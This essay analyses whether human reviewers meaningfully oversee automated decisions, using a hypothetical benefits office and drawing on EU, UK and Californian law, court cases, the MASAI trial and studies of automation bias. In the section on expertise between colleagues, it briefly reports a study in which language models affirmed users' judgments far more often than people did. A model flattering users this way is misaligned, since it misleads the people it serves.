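A refusal from the benefits office has legal effects. The office needs a law that authorises the software to send letters by itself, but probably doesn't need one if reviewers read each file and then decide. The 24-hour hold is harder to classify, because reviewers have time to read only 144 letters a day properly, and the other 856 go out because nobody stopped them. It would be odd to claim that a person took part in those 856 decisions just because someone could have stopped the letters.

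### Why a later signature may not settle it

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. A lender received negative information from SCHUFA about a woman, called OQ in the judgment, and then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

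The CJEU rejected that last point and read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explained, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, so the case depended on whether a score could count as a decision. The judges relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and the scoring company needs one of the three exceptions.

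The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone were treated as having made a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A bank can't solve this by having an employee sign the refusal, because another company has already made the automated decision by the time the employee opens the file. Laux and Ruschemeier take the ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise, as long as the outcome depends decisively on the software's output.

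But the ruling doesn't make every score a decision. The judges did not specify how often a lender would have to depart from the scores for Article 22 not to apply. Their concern about a gap in legal protection also depended on three parties being involved. The benefits office runs its own software and can explain its own refusals, so a court might treat its reviewers more leniently.

A court that counted how often reviewers disagree with the software would face the same problem as a manager who tracks override rates, because even a perfect reviewer would agree with the benefits software in 96% of cases.

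### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act covers some of the same decisions as Article 22 of the GDPR, but its human oversight rules apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of certain products, as well as systems for listed uses such as education, credit scoring and public services. The oversight rules probably don't apply to benefits software that only follows fixed rules written by people, whereas Article 22 applies whether or not the software uses AI.

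The Act splits the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
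- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed, this list covers knowledge and power well. It doesn't address whether overseers want to reduce the risks, and barely addresses whether they are alert enough to do so.

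The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said exactly who the overseer is. She says companies often pay former senior staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them.

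Article 14 doesn't require an ordinary high-risk system to wait for a person's approval. Baum and Laux argue that it requires someone who can correct a process from outside, while many people read Article 22 as requiring someone inside it. If the reviewers had the right skills and tools, the benefits office's 24-hour hold could therefore satisfy Article 14 and still produce 856 decisions a day that count as solely automated under Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier likewise conclude that complying with the AI Act's oversight rules doesn't stop a decision from counting as automated under the GDPR.

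The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, a quarter get past both. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so the real figure could be closer to half. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The second check may matter most in those settings, because a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

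### When the duties start

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| New, for a listed use such as credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
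| New, in a regulated product such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date, with a significant design change afterwards | Once the design changes |
| Already in use before the relevant date and meant for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without a change |
| Any other system already in use before the relevant date, with no significant change | No date |

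A benefits office that began using an AI system in 2025 and doesn't change its design has until August 2030 to comply. If the office buys a newly developed system in 2028, it has to comply from the first day. A private lender that has used an unchanged system since 2025 may never have to comply, which gives it a reason to avoid major improvements.

The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy" and do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

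The delay doesn't affect the GDPR, so Article 22 remains the rule that organisations in the EU must follow now. The delay also leaves time to write the missing standards, which are supposed to turn Article 14's broad abilities into something an engineer or auditor can check. In an episode of the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface* recorded before the postponement became law, Johann Laux said that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was writing a standard on human oversight but was not close to finishing.

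### Can a law make people less biased?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, not the opposite tendency to distrust correct outputs. It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but doesn't require anyone to reduce it.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't meet this duty just by putting a warning in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and an unchecked measure can't be assumed to make it so. On the podcast, Laux imagined a company that hands its new overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then ticks a box. He said somebody would have to test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions work.

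The duty also falls only on the provider, which controls the screen layout and the instructions, even though the deployer controls the workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how far people defer to a machine. The company that sold the benefits office its software did not decide that each reviewer would have 86 seconds per application. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should share the duty, because they read the "competence" and "training" in Article 26 together with Article 14. Their reading is plausible, although Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

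Proving a breach would be even harder. One bad approval doesn't show automation bias, since careful reviewers also make mistakes, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider it too slow and expensive to re-enact the process as an experiment afterwards. They expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the conditions in which the reviewer worked, for example by checking time stamps for suspiciously quick decisions. Langer and colleagues list recognising automation bias among the requirements that still lack a clear standard.

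People sometimes disagree about what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider promises that its hiring software will select candidates from every group at a rate at least 80% of that for the most successful group. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software fails the provider's test, but the overseer may look at the candidates and consider the selection fair. EU discrimination law might not settle the disagreement, because courts have relied more on context than on such statistics.

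For decisions with a known right answer, automation bias may be easier to prove than Laux and Ruschemeier suggest. The benefits office could plant the same test cases in two sets of files and show the software's wrong answer in only one set. If reviewers got 70% of the cases right without the software's answer and only 40% with it, the difference would be good evidence of automation bias. A low score alone would not be good evidence, because the cases might be hard. The office would have to run this test before any dispute arose, which is a reason for a standard to require it.

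Because the Act names only automation bias, Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may design systems that nudge people towards overriding them. They suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to mistakes that hand power to a machine. That preference is defensible, but it can mean more wrong decisions for applicants. In the benefits office, reviewers who became more suspicious could leave 42 wrong decisions, compared with 40 by the software alone.

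Article 14 doesn't apply to a system with a listed use if its provider decides that the system isn't high-risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely even on a system that is only meant to support them. A provider that classifies a system this way therefore assumes that people will resist the bias that Article 14 warns about.

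### The UK and California

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and later rewrote it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's characteristics or predict their behaviour. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but ministers can do so by regulation. These provisions have been in force since 5 February 2026.

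The UK also relaxed the ban itself, which now mainly applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. With most other data, an organisation may let software make significant decisions alone, as long as it informs the people affected and lets them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

California's privacy regulator completed more concrete rules in September 2025. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. A system with a human reviewer falls outside these rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until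 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

California's test is the easiest of these to apply to a real reviewer. Someone who reads only the software's summary and never opens the payslips has not analysed other relevant information, whatever their job title. Under the UK's test, a court would have to decide whether 86 seconds with a file is "meaningful", and reasonable judges could disagree. (California's rules bind businesses and not public bodies, so a benefits office there could ignore them.)

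### Review beforehand or a right to object

A right to human review before a decision is different from a right to contest the decision later. Article 22 of the GDPR requires human involvement before the decision by default, but when an exception applies, the protection comes afterwards. The UK has made protection after the decision the default for most data. California requires businesses to let people opt out of automated decision-making technology, but a business can often avoid this by offering an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act gives applicants neither right because it only places duties on organisations.

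Review before a decision takes effect can protect people who would never complain, and it can stop a wrongful refusal before someone misses the rent. A right to object helps only those who suspect a mistake and have the energy to pursue it. It also can't correct the benefits office's wrongful payments, because the people who receive them have no reason to object.

But the person who handles an objection has the applicant's own account, which the first reviewer lacked. An applicant with two part-time jobs can point to the wage that the software counted twice. The reviewer can then spend ten minutes on that file instead of 86 seconds on every file. A law that offers only a right to object still leaves the applicant to find the error, which is hard if the letter gives no more detail than "income above limit".

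### How far do these laws assume one person and one moment?

| Rule | Who must act | When | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone acting for the organisation | In making the decision, or on request afterwards | Unspecified |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The people whom the deployer assigns | While the system is in use | To disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system |
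| AI Act, biometric matches | At least two people | Before anyone acts on the match | To withhold confirmation |
| UK, 2025 Act | Someone whose involvement is meaningful | In taking the decision, or on request afterwards | Largely unspecified |
| California's rules | A reviewer who can interpret the output | Before the decision, or on appeal | To change or overturn the decision |

California's definition comes closest to the individual-centred model, since it describes one reviewer analysing one output. The GDPR and the UK Act also focus on single decisions, but both provide for human intervention later, when the applicant objects. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the decision may occur when a scoring company calculates a number. In that case, a reviewer at the bank steps in after the decision has been made, and may not work for the company that made it.

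The AI Act is the least tied to the model of one person reviewing one decision. It allows several overseers, and their work lasts as long as the system is in use. Looking for "anomalies" and "unexpected performance" also makes more sense across hundreds of decisions than within one. But the power to override applies to a "particular situation", and neither article explicitly requires anyone to read a sample of past decisions or look for patterns in them.

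The team leader's Friday review of refusals would easily count as monitoring under the deployer's duty, but it does not satisfy Article 22 for a claimant whose letter went out on Tuesday. If the leader gets the two-job rule corrected, that may protect more people than any single override. However, of the laws compared here, only the AI Act gives the office a legal reason to assign someone to this review, and it will do so in December 2027 at the earliest.

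## Why does the model of one person at one moment fit many kinds of review poorly?

A team leader who reads a week's refusals every Friday can find things that a reviewer handling a single live case will probably miss. The individual-centred model leaves out that work. Critics object to the model on several grounds, some much stronger than others.

### Errors that no single file shows

Suppose that half of the benefits office's 1,000 daily applications come from the east of the city and half from the west. The software still gets 40 decisions wrong in total, 10 for the east and 30 for the west. The west has more errors because the software uses an old table of rents for that area.

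Each reviewer's 250 files include about 125 from each side, with two or three wrong decisions from the east and seven or eight from the west. A reviewer who catches half of them finds about one eastern error and four western ones that day. This is weak evidence that the software is worse for the west. Even if it were equally bad for both sides, there would be a 37.5% chance that five errors would split at least as unevenly as four to one. On about one day in six, this reviewer will catch at least as many eastern errors as western ones.

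The reviewer also has no particular reason to sort the errors by district rather than by age, landlord or type of job. If there were 20 unrelated ways of dividing the files in half, seven or eight would look this lopsided by chance on a typical day.

After 20 working days, the office has records of 20,000 decisions. Reviewers caught half of the errors, correcting about 100 in the east and 300 in the west. If the program treated east and west alike, each figure would be about 200, and chance would rarely move it by more than 20. The gap is still clear if the records also include the 1% of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturned, which brings the totals to about 198 in the east and 394 in the west.

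Correcting files one at a time doesn't fix the table of rents, either. If reviewers catch half the errors on each side, 5 a day remain in the east and 15 in the west, so a western applicant is still three times as likely to be left with an uncorrected error.

This argument is sound, but it is a stronger objection to assuming one moment than to assuming one person. A single reviewer who kept a tally for a month would count about 25 eastern errors and 75 western ones, a clear enough difference. The reviewer would need a record of past cases and their districts, time away from the queue, and someone to tell about the pattern. Crootof and colleagues suggest that designers plan for this. A diagnostic program might need to respond differently to a doctor who reports one error, the head of a practice who has found a pattern of errors, and a hospital administrator who decides whether and when staff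 should use the program.

Some failures don't happen in one place, even within a single case. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes errors that build up across a model, the documents it retrieves, the screen, the operator and the institution, while the work looks ordinary. For example, a system might retrieve an outdated rule, summarise it without the date, and present the result as certain. The paper is a perspective piece without new measurements, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

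### Who intervened?

Suppose the office sends disputed refusals to a panel of three, which votes two to one to overturn one of them. It is hard to say whether "the human" intervened, because the members disagreed and none of them could have overturned the refusal alone. Appeals fit the model just as poorly, since a reviewer may approve a refusal in March and a tribunal may reverse it in July. An auditor who reads 50 old files and gets the income rule changed affects thousands of later decisions without changing the outcome of any of those 50 files.

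Crootof and colleagues find that people much further from the decision also influence it. For a self-driving lorry, they list the engineers who set the software's confidence thresholds, the insurers who judge the lorry safe enough, the employer who orders drivers to use it, the inspectors who study crashes, and the city officials who lay out the streets. A regulator who considers only the person at the wheel will place no requirements on the others. Crootof and colleagues see the same narrow focus in the debate about autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted any definition to focus on selecting and attacking targets, which leaves out the people who build and train programs that recommend targets.

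This objection is weaker than it looks. Courts treat a panel's vote as the panel's decision without identifying one judge who made it, and an office can record who did what at each stage of an appeal. Problems arise when a rule or form requires a single name and time. It makes more sense to ask whether the procedure as a whole could have changed the outcome before the harm occurred, and who would have had to take which steps.

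### A reviewer's power depends on other people

The benefits reviewers have 86 seconds per file because somebody decided to employ four of them. They also didn't choose the screen, the five o'clock deadline or the way the office judges their work. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that scarce time, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for officials to rely on the software. He adds that a right to override has to work in practice as well as on paper.

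Many US states require doctors to consult a program that scores patients before prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind the program insists that the score doesn't replace the doctor's judgment. But according to Crootof and colleagues, a doctor who overrules the program risks prosecution for overprescribing. This gives doctors a strong reason to follow the score, even though researchers worry that the program flags cancer patients as people who go from doctor to doctor for drugs.

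Adding a person to an automated system creates new tasks, such as handing over control in an emergency, so the combination can fail even when the person and the machine are each good at their own work. Crootof and colleagues call the lawmakers' usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Because machines are good at repetitive work and people are good at judging unusual situations, lawmakers expect that pairing them will combine their strengths. Crootof and colleagues cite 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off less than a second before impact. Even if people are better than software at dealing with strange debris on the road, they can't do it well with so little notice.

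They also complain that lawmakers rarely explain what the person is for. They list nine possible roles, and one person can hold several. The last column gives examples of these roles in the benefits office.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt a general rule to unusual circumstances, or counter bias | Removing a wage that the software counted twice |
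| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Halting all letters after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Explaining a refusal to the applicant |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Listening to the applicant's account |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Signing the letter |
| Stand-in | Prove that somebody has done something about automation | Letting the office tell a minister that staff check everything |
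| Friction | Slow the process down | Making 1,000 refusals take a week |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job | Keeping four reviewers employed |
| Interface | Help people deal with the software | Entering details for someone who can't use the website |

These roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains refusals needs to understand how the software reached them, but doesn't need a veto. Someone who is only there to take the blame needs no powers. An organisation that only wants someone to blame, or a human to be present, will probably claim to want error correction, so it helps to check which powers the person actually has.

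Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to regulate the whole human-machine system, including its screens, training, workloads and chain of command. US railway rules are a detailed example. Designers of automatic train controls must keep the operator "in the loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time, explain the system's actions promptly, and use no more than seven colours on a display. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that somebody can later compare them with experience. If a benefits office had to record its assumption that "a reviewer can judge a file in 86 seconds", it might discover that this was wrong.

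Rules like these are expensive. The examples come from trains, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where mistakes can kill, and Crootof and colleagues accept that regulation this heavy won't always be appropriate. They also criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act for dividing duties between providers and users so that "nobody is really responsible for the human-machine system as a whole." The deployer's duties in Article 26 of the final Act partly address this, but they don't limit how many files an overseer handles.

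The basic argument seems right. The same reviewer offers much less protection with 86 seconds per file than with ten minutes. But better conditions may not be enough, since the physicians in the heart-sound trial often followed the AI's wrong answers even though they could hear the recordings themselves.

### The moral crumple zone

It seems unfair to blame a reviewer alone for a failure when other people decide how much the reviewer can do. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this problem after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system.

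One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor, which shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through because somebody had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed its position. No instrument directly showed how much cooling water was left, so the operators inferred the amount from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

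Within two weeks of the accident, newspapers were blaming human error. A presidential commission called the underlying problems systemic, but wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but they were acting on wrong information in a control room other people had designed. The plant's managers had also known about the clogging for weeks and chosen not to shut the reactor down.

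Crootof and colleagues describe a similar case, the August 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and another ship, which killed ten sailors. The captain distrusted the error-prone new navigation system and used it in manual mode, without knowing that this removed some of its safeguards. Steering control then passed to the wrong station, and the notice showing which station had control was so small that neither of the two helmsmen noticed. The navy charged the captain with homicide. Nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system is known to have faced any consequences.

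In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Green reports that all three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline.

Still, a detective who arrests somebody on an obviously bad match does something wrong, and so did the Tempe operator who wasn't watching the road. The idea of a moral crumple zone shouldn't excuse people who had a real chance to prevent harm. It is more useful as a warning against ending an investigation too early. The benefits office's log records which reviewer approved each wrong refusal, but has no field for the manager who set the workload at 250 files or the supplier who left payslips off the first screen, so investigators who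 use only that log will always blame the reviewer.

### Expertise between colleagues

The individual-centred model treats expertise as something a reviewer has on their own. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that expertise instead arises between people, much as some researchers hold that awareness belongs to a whole system of people and tools. Banks relies on work by Pakarinen and Huising, who found evidence for this in radiology, policing, financial trading and law. If they are right, a person's ability to oversee software depends on their relationships with other users, its developers and the people it affects.

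In the benefits office, for example, one reviewer might find a doubled wage and take it for a typing mistake. Over lunch, a colleague mentions that she has seen three that week. They ask the developers, who discover that the doubling happens whenever an applicant has two jobs.

Banks worries that AI will make such conversations rarer. A numerical risk score or a convincing paragraph gives an impression of certainty, so professionals may see less need to ask a colleague. She also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted the models that did this. People who get used to such agreement may find it harder to take criticism from colleagues.

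This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence about workload. A chatbot that flatters its users differs greatly from a program that scores benefit claims. A direct test would compare how many errors reviewers catch when they can and can't consult each other. Colleagues can also talk each other into a mistake, which is a reason to keep some second opinions independent. Individual skill matters too. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists coped best with wrong suggestions, although they presumably learned much of that skill from other radiologists. Even so, an office that gives each reviewer a private queue and no time to talk will probably be slow to discover the two-job problem.

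### Should the public approve the algorithm first?

Green's survey of 41 policy documents suggests that governments have mostly ignored these difficulties. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. Ten of these concern risk-scoring tools in US criminal justice and child welfare, and present the freedom to override a score as a safeguard against mistakes. The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input. They suggest the person should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and consider other information, but none defines "meaningful" precisely.

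Green's first criticism is that the experiments on reviewers' accuracy suggest people mostly can't do what these policies ask. The second is that requiring a reviewer therefore makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use, and shifts responsibility from the officials who chose it to the staff who operate it.

A 2016 case, *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, illustrates the false reassurance. The state's supreme court had doubts about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, but it let judges consult the program in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the program's score. Green considers this circular, because judges have no reason to look at a score that can't change any sentence, and if the score can change sentences, the court needed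 to deal with its doubts about the program.

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be forbidden however accurate the software became. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
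- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make most or all of the decision.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit.

An agency that planned to rely on reviewers would have to test whether they improved decisions, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring them afterwards. It would also have to publish its reasoning and wait for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Green bases the proposal partly on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

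This would help with the benefits office's worst problem. A trial on old applications could reveal the errors in the west before the software sent any letters, and residents could ask about them at a public meeting.

Public approval can also settle questions that no reviewer has the authority to answer. Rahwan (2017) argues in *Society-in-the-Loop* that one expert can oversee a system with a goal everyone shares, such as landing a plane safely. But society has to negotiate how much risk self-driving cars should impose on pedestrians to protect passengers, because the two groups' interests conflict. The benefits office faces a similar conflict over whether wrongly refusing one person is worse than wrongly paying three. Each reviewer currently decides this privately whenever a file is in doubt.

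Green concedes that getting the public to take part is still difficult. A majority might also approve software whose errors fall on a minority. And a council that votes in January can't catch a faulty update in June, so the monitoring Green asks for may matter more than the vote.

### What is individual review good for?

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov decided that this was probably a false alarm and, contrary to his orders, did not respond with force. He found out about 20 minutes later that he was right. Crootof and colleagues use the story to show that some distrust of machines is useful. It is only one case, and people remember it because Petrov guessed correctly. But a month of pooled records would not have helped him, and review after the fact can't undo a nuclear war. Evictions pose the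 same problem on a smaller scale. By the time reviewers can see the pattern in the west of the city in a month's records, the software has made 600 wrong decisions there.

People may also be owed a hearing of their own case, even if hearings don't lower the average error rate. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment and assumes that doctors can give a blood transfusion. That assumption holds for most patients, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows the patient can adjust for this.

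Some people go further and argue that leaving an important decision to software treats the person affected as an object, so a human must take part. Crootof and colleagues prefer a more modest version, that a human is valuable for what they can do, such as listening, explaining and responding to a challenge. An appeals officer who talks to the applicant can do all of this, unlike a reviewer who sees only the file. The right to a hearing is therefore a good argument for having one person judge one case, but that person will often judge it better on appeal than at the moment of decision.

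Individual review also has the advantage of making somebody answerable for the result. Rahwan argues that a person who will bear the consequences of a system's mistakes has an incentive to prevent them. Ali Shah, who helps businesses use AI responsibly, said on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast that having somebody accountable for a decision such as a loan is central to the "social covenant". But naming a person who has no power only creates a moral crumple zone. Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold a person responsible if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The benefits office could name a reviewer who meets those conditions for each decision, and a manager responsible for the workload and the rules.

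Shared duties are easier to neglect. If two reviewers each catch half of the errors independently, together they catch 75%. If each is less careful because the other will also look, and each catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, barely more than one careful reviewer would alone. So a panel or a second reading still needs individuals with definite tasks.

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, would instead take away the individual's discretion, arguing that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore an AI's advice when they would benefit from it most. Himmelreich thinks that decision makers who know their limits should commit in advance to following the AI, as Odysseus bound himself to the mast because he knew he would be unable to resist the Sirens. This could work for a task at which software reliably does better than people. But somebody still has to check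 that the software remains better, and the patient who refuses transfusions still needs a doctor who can depart from the software's advice.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. Without human involvement, the system sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check, charged people with fraud if they didn't reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these fraud findings to be wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The two sets of cases may have differed, but this suggests that individual review prevented many false accusations, though it still left many in place. Someone checking a random sample of 20 fully automated findings would have expected to find about 19 wrong, which is more than enough reason to switch the system off.

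## How do other forms of review work, and what do they miss?

Reviewing a small sample of cases would have exposed the problem with Michigan's MIDAS system, but it would have cleared only the people in the sample. Reviews done outside the live queue often find a problem without helping everyone it has already harmed. How many of those people get help depends on who does the review, what they see, and what happens once they find something.

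### Checking a random sample

Suppose the benefits office sends all 1,000 letters and then has experienced caseworkers check a random sample of 50 of the day's decisions. They see each complete file, including the payslips. At ten minutes a file, two of the four reviewers could do this with time to spare.

Each decision has a 96% chance of being right, so the chance that all 50 are right is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%. The caseworkers therefore have about an 87% chance of finding at least one error. But on average the sample contains only two of the 40 wrong decisions (50 × 0.04). If the caseworkers correct only those two, the other 38 applicants still have wrong decisions.

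These figures assume that the caseworkers recognise every error they see. If they recognise half, the chance of finding at least one error falls to about 64%, and they correct the decision for one applicant a day on average.

Reviewing a sample helps more people when an error found in it leads to a search for others like it. Suppose 12 of the 40 daily errors come from wages that the software counted twice. A caseworker has about a 46% chance of drawing at least one of these on any given day, and a 95% chance over five days. After finding one, the office could correct only that file, or it could look up everyone with two jobs who applied in the past 20 working days and find about 240 people with the same error. The sample takes the same work either way, but the search requires someone with the authority to order it and a database that records how many jobs each applicant has.

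Random samples also give a fair estimate of the error rate. After 20 days the caseworkers would have checked 1,000 files and found about 40 errors, so the true rate would probably be between 3% and 5%. If they picked only files that looked doubtful, they would find more errors per hour but lose this estimate.

Reviewers may prefer to choose which cases they check. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, small groups had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for points the AI had awarded unjustly, or making sure borderline students got a fair grade. The benefits office could combine random and targeted checks, for example by drawing 30 files at random and choosing 20 in which the income records contradict each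 other.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. If a fault affects two applicants a day, a daily sample of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. On average, reviewers would take about ten working days to find the first case, and by then the fault would have affected about 20 people.

### A second reader

In double reading, a second person judges the same case as the first, usually before anyone acts on it, so the review can still prevent harm. It is standard in European breast screening, where guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a pooled estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for roughly every 2,300 second readings, which is a lot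 of work in countries that are short of radiologists.

Breast-screening programmes differ in how independent the second opinion is. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle the result, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second reader can see the first reader's conclusion. Two radiologists there discuss difficult cases and decide together whether to call the woman back for tests.

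Lång and colleagues ran a trial in Skåne called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) to test whether software could be used to choose which scans need a second reader. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the usual two readers without it. The software gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. Scans that scored 10 got two readers and the rest got one.

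The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists looked at each scan first without the marks and then with them, but they could see the risk score throughout. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

The first results covered about 80,000 women and served as a safety check. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported cancers and workload for everyone in the trial. The main result required two years of follow-up because it concerned interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported that result in January.

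| Result | One or two readers, with AI | Two readers, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

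The researchers decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. They observed 12% fewer, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more. So the trial is good evidence that the AI arrangement, which cut the radiologists' readings by 44%, isn't much worse than two readers. It doesn't establish that interval cancers fell, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also points out.

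Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have been diagnosed within the follow-up period. Finding them early may have saved lives, especially as most of the extra invasive ones were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but some might never have caused any trouble.

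The trial also can't isolate the second reader's contribution, because it tested two changes together. Most women in the AI group had one radiologist instead of two, and that radiologist had help from software. Screening missed a cancer in about 82 women in the AI group, compared with about 93 in the group with two human readers.

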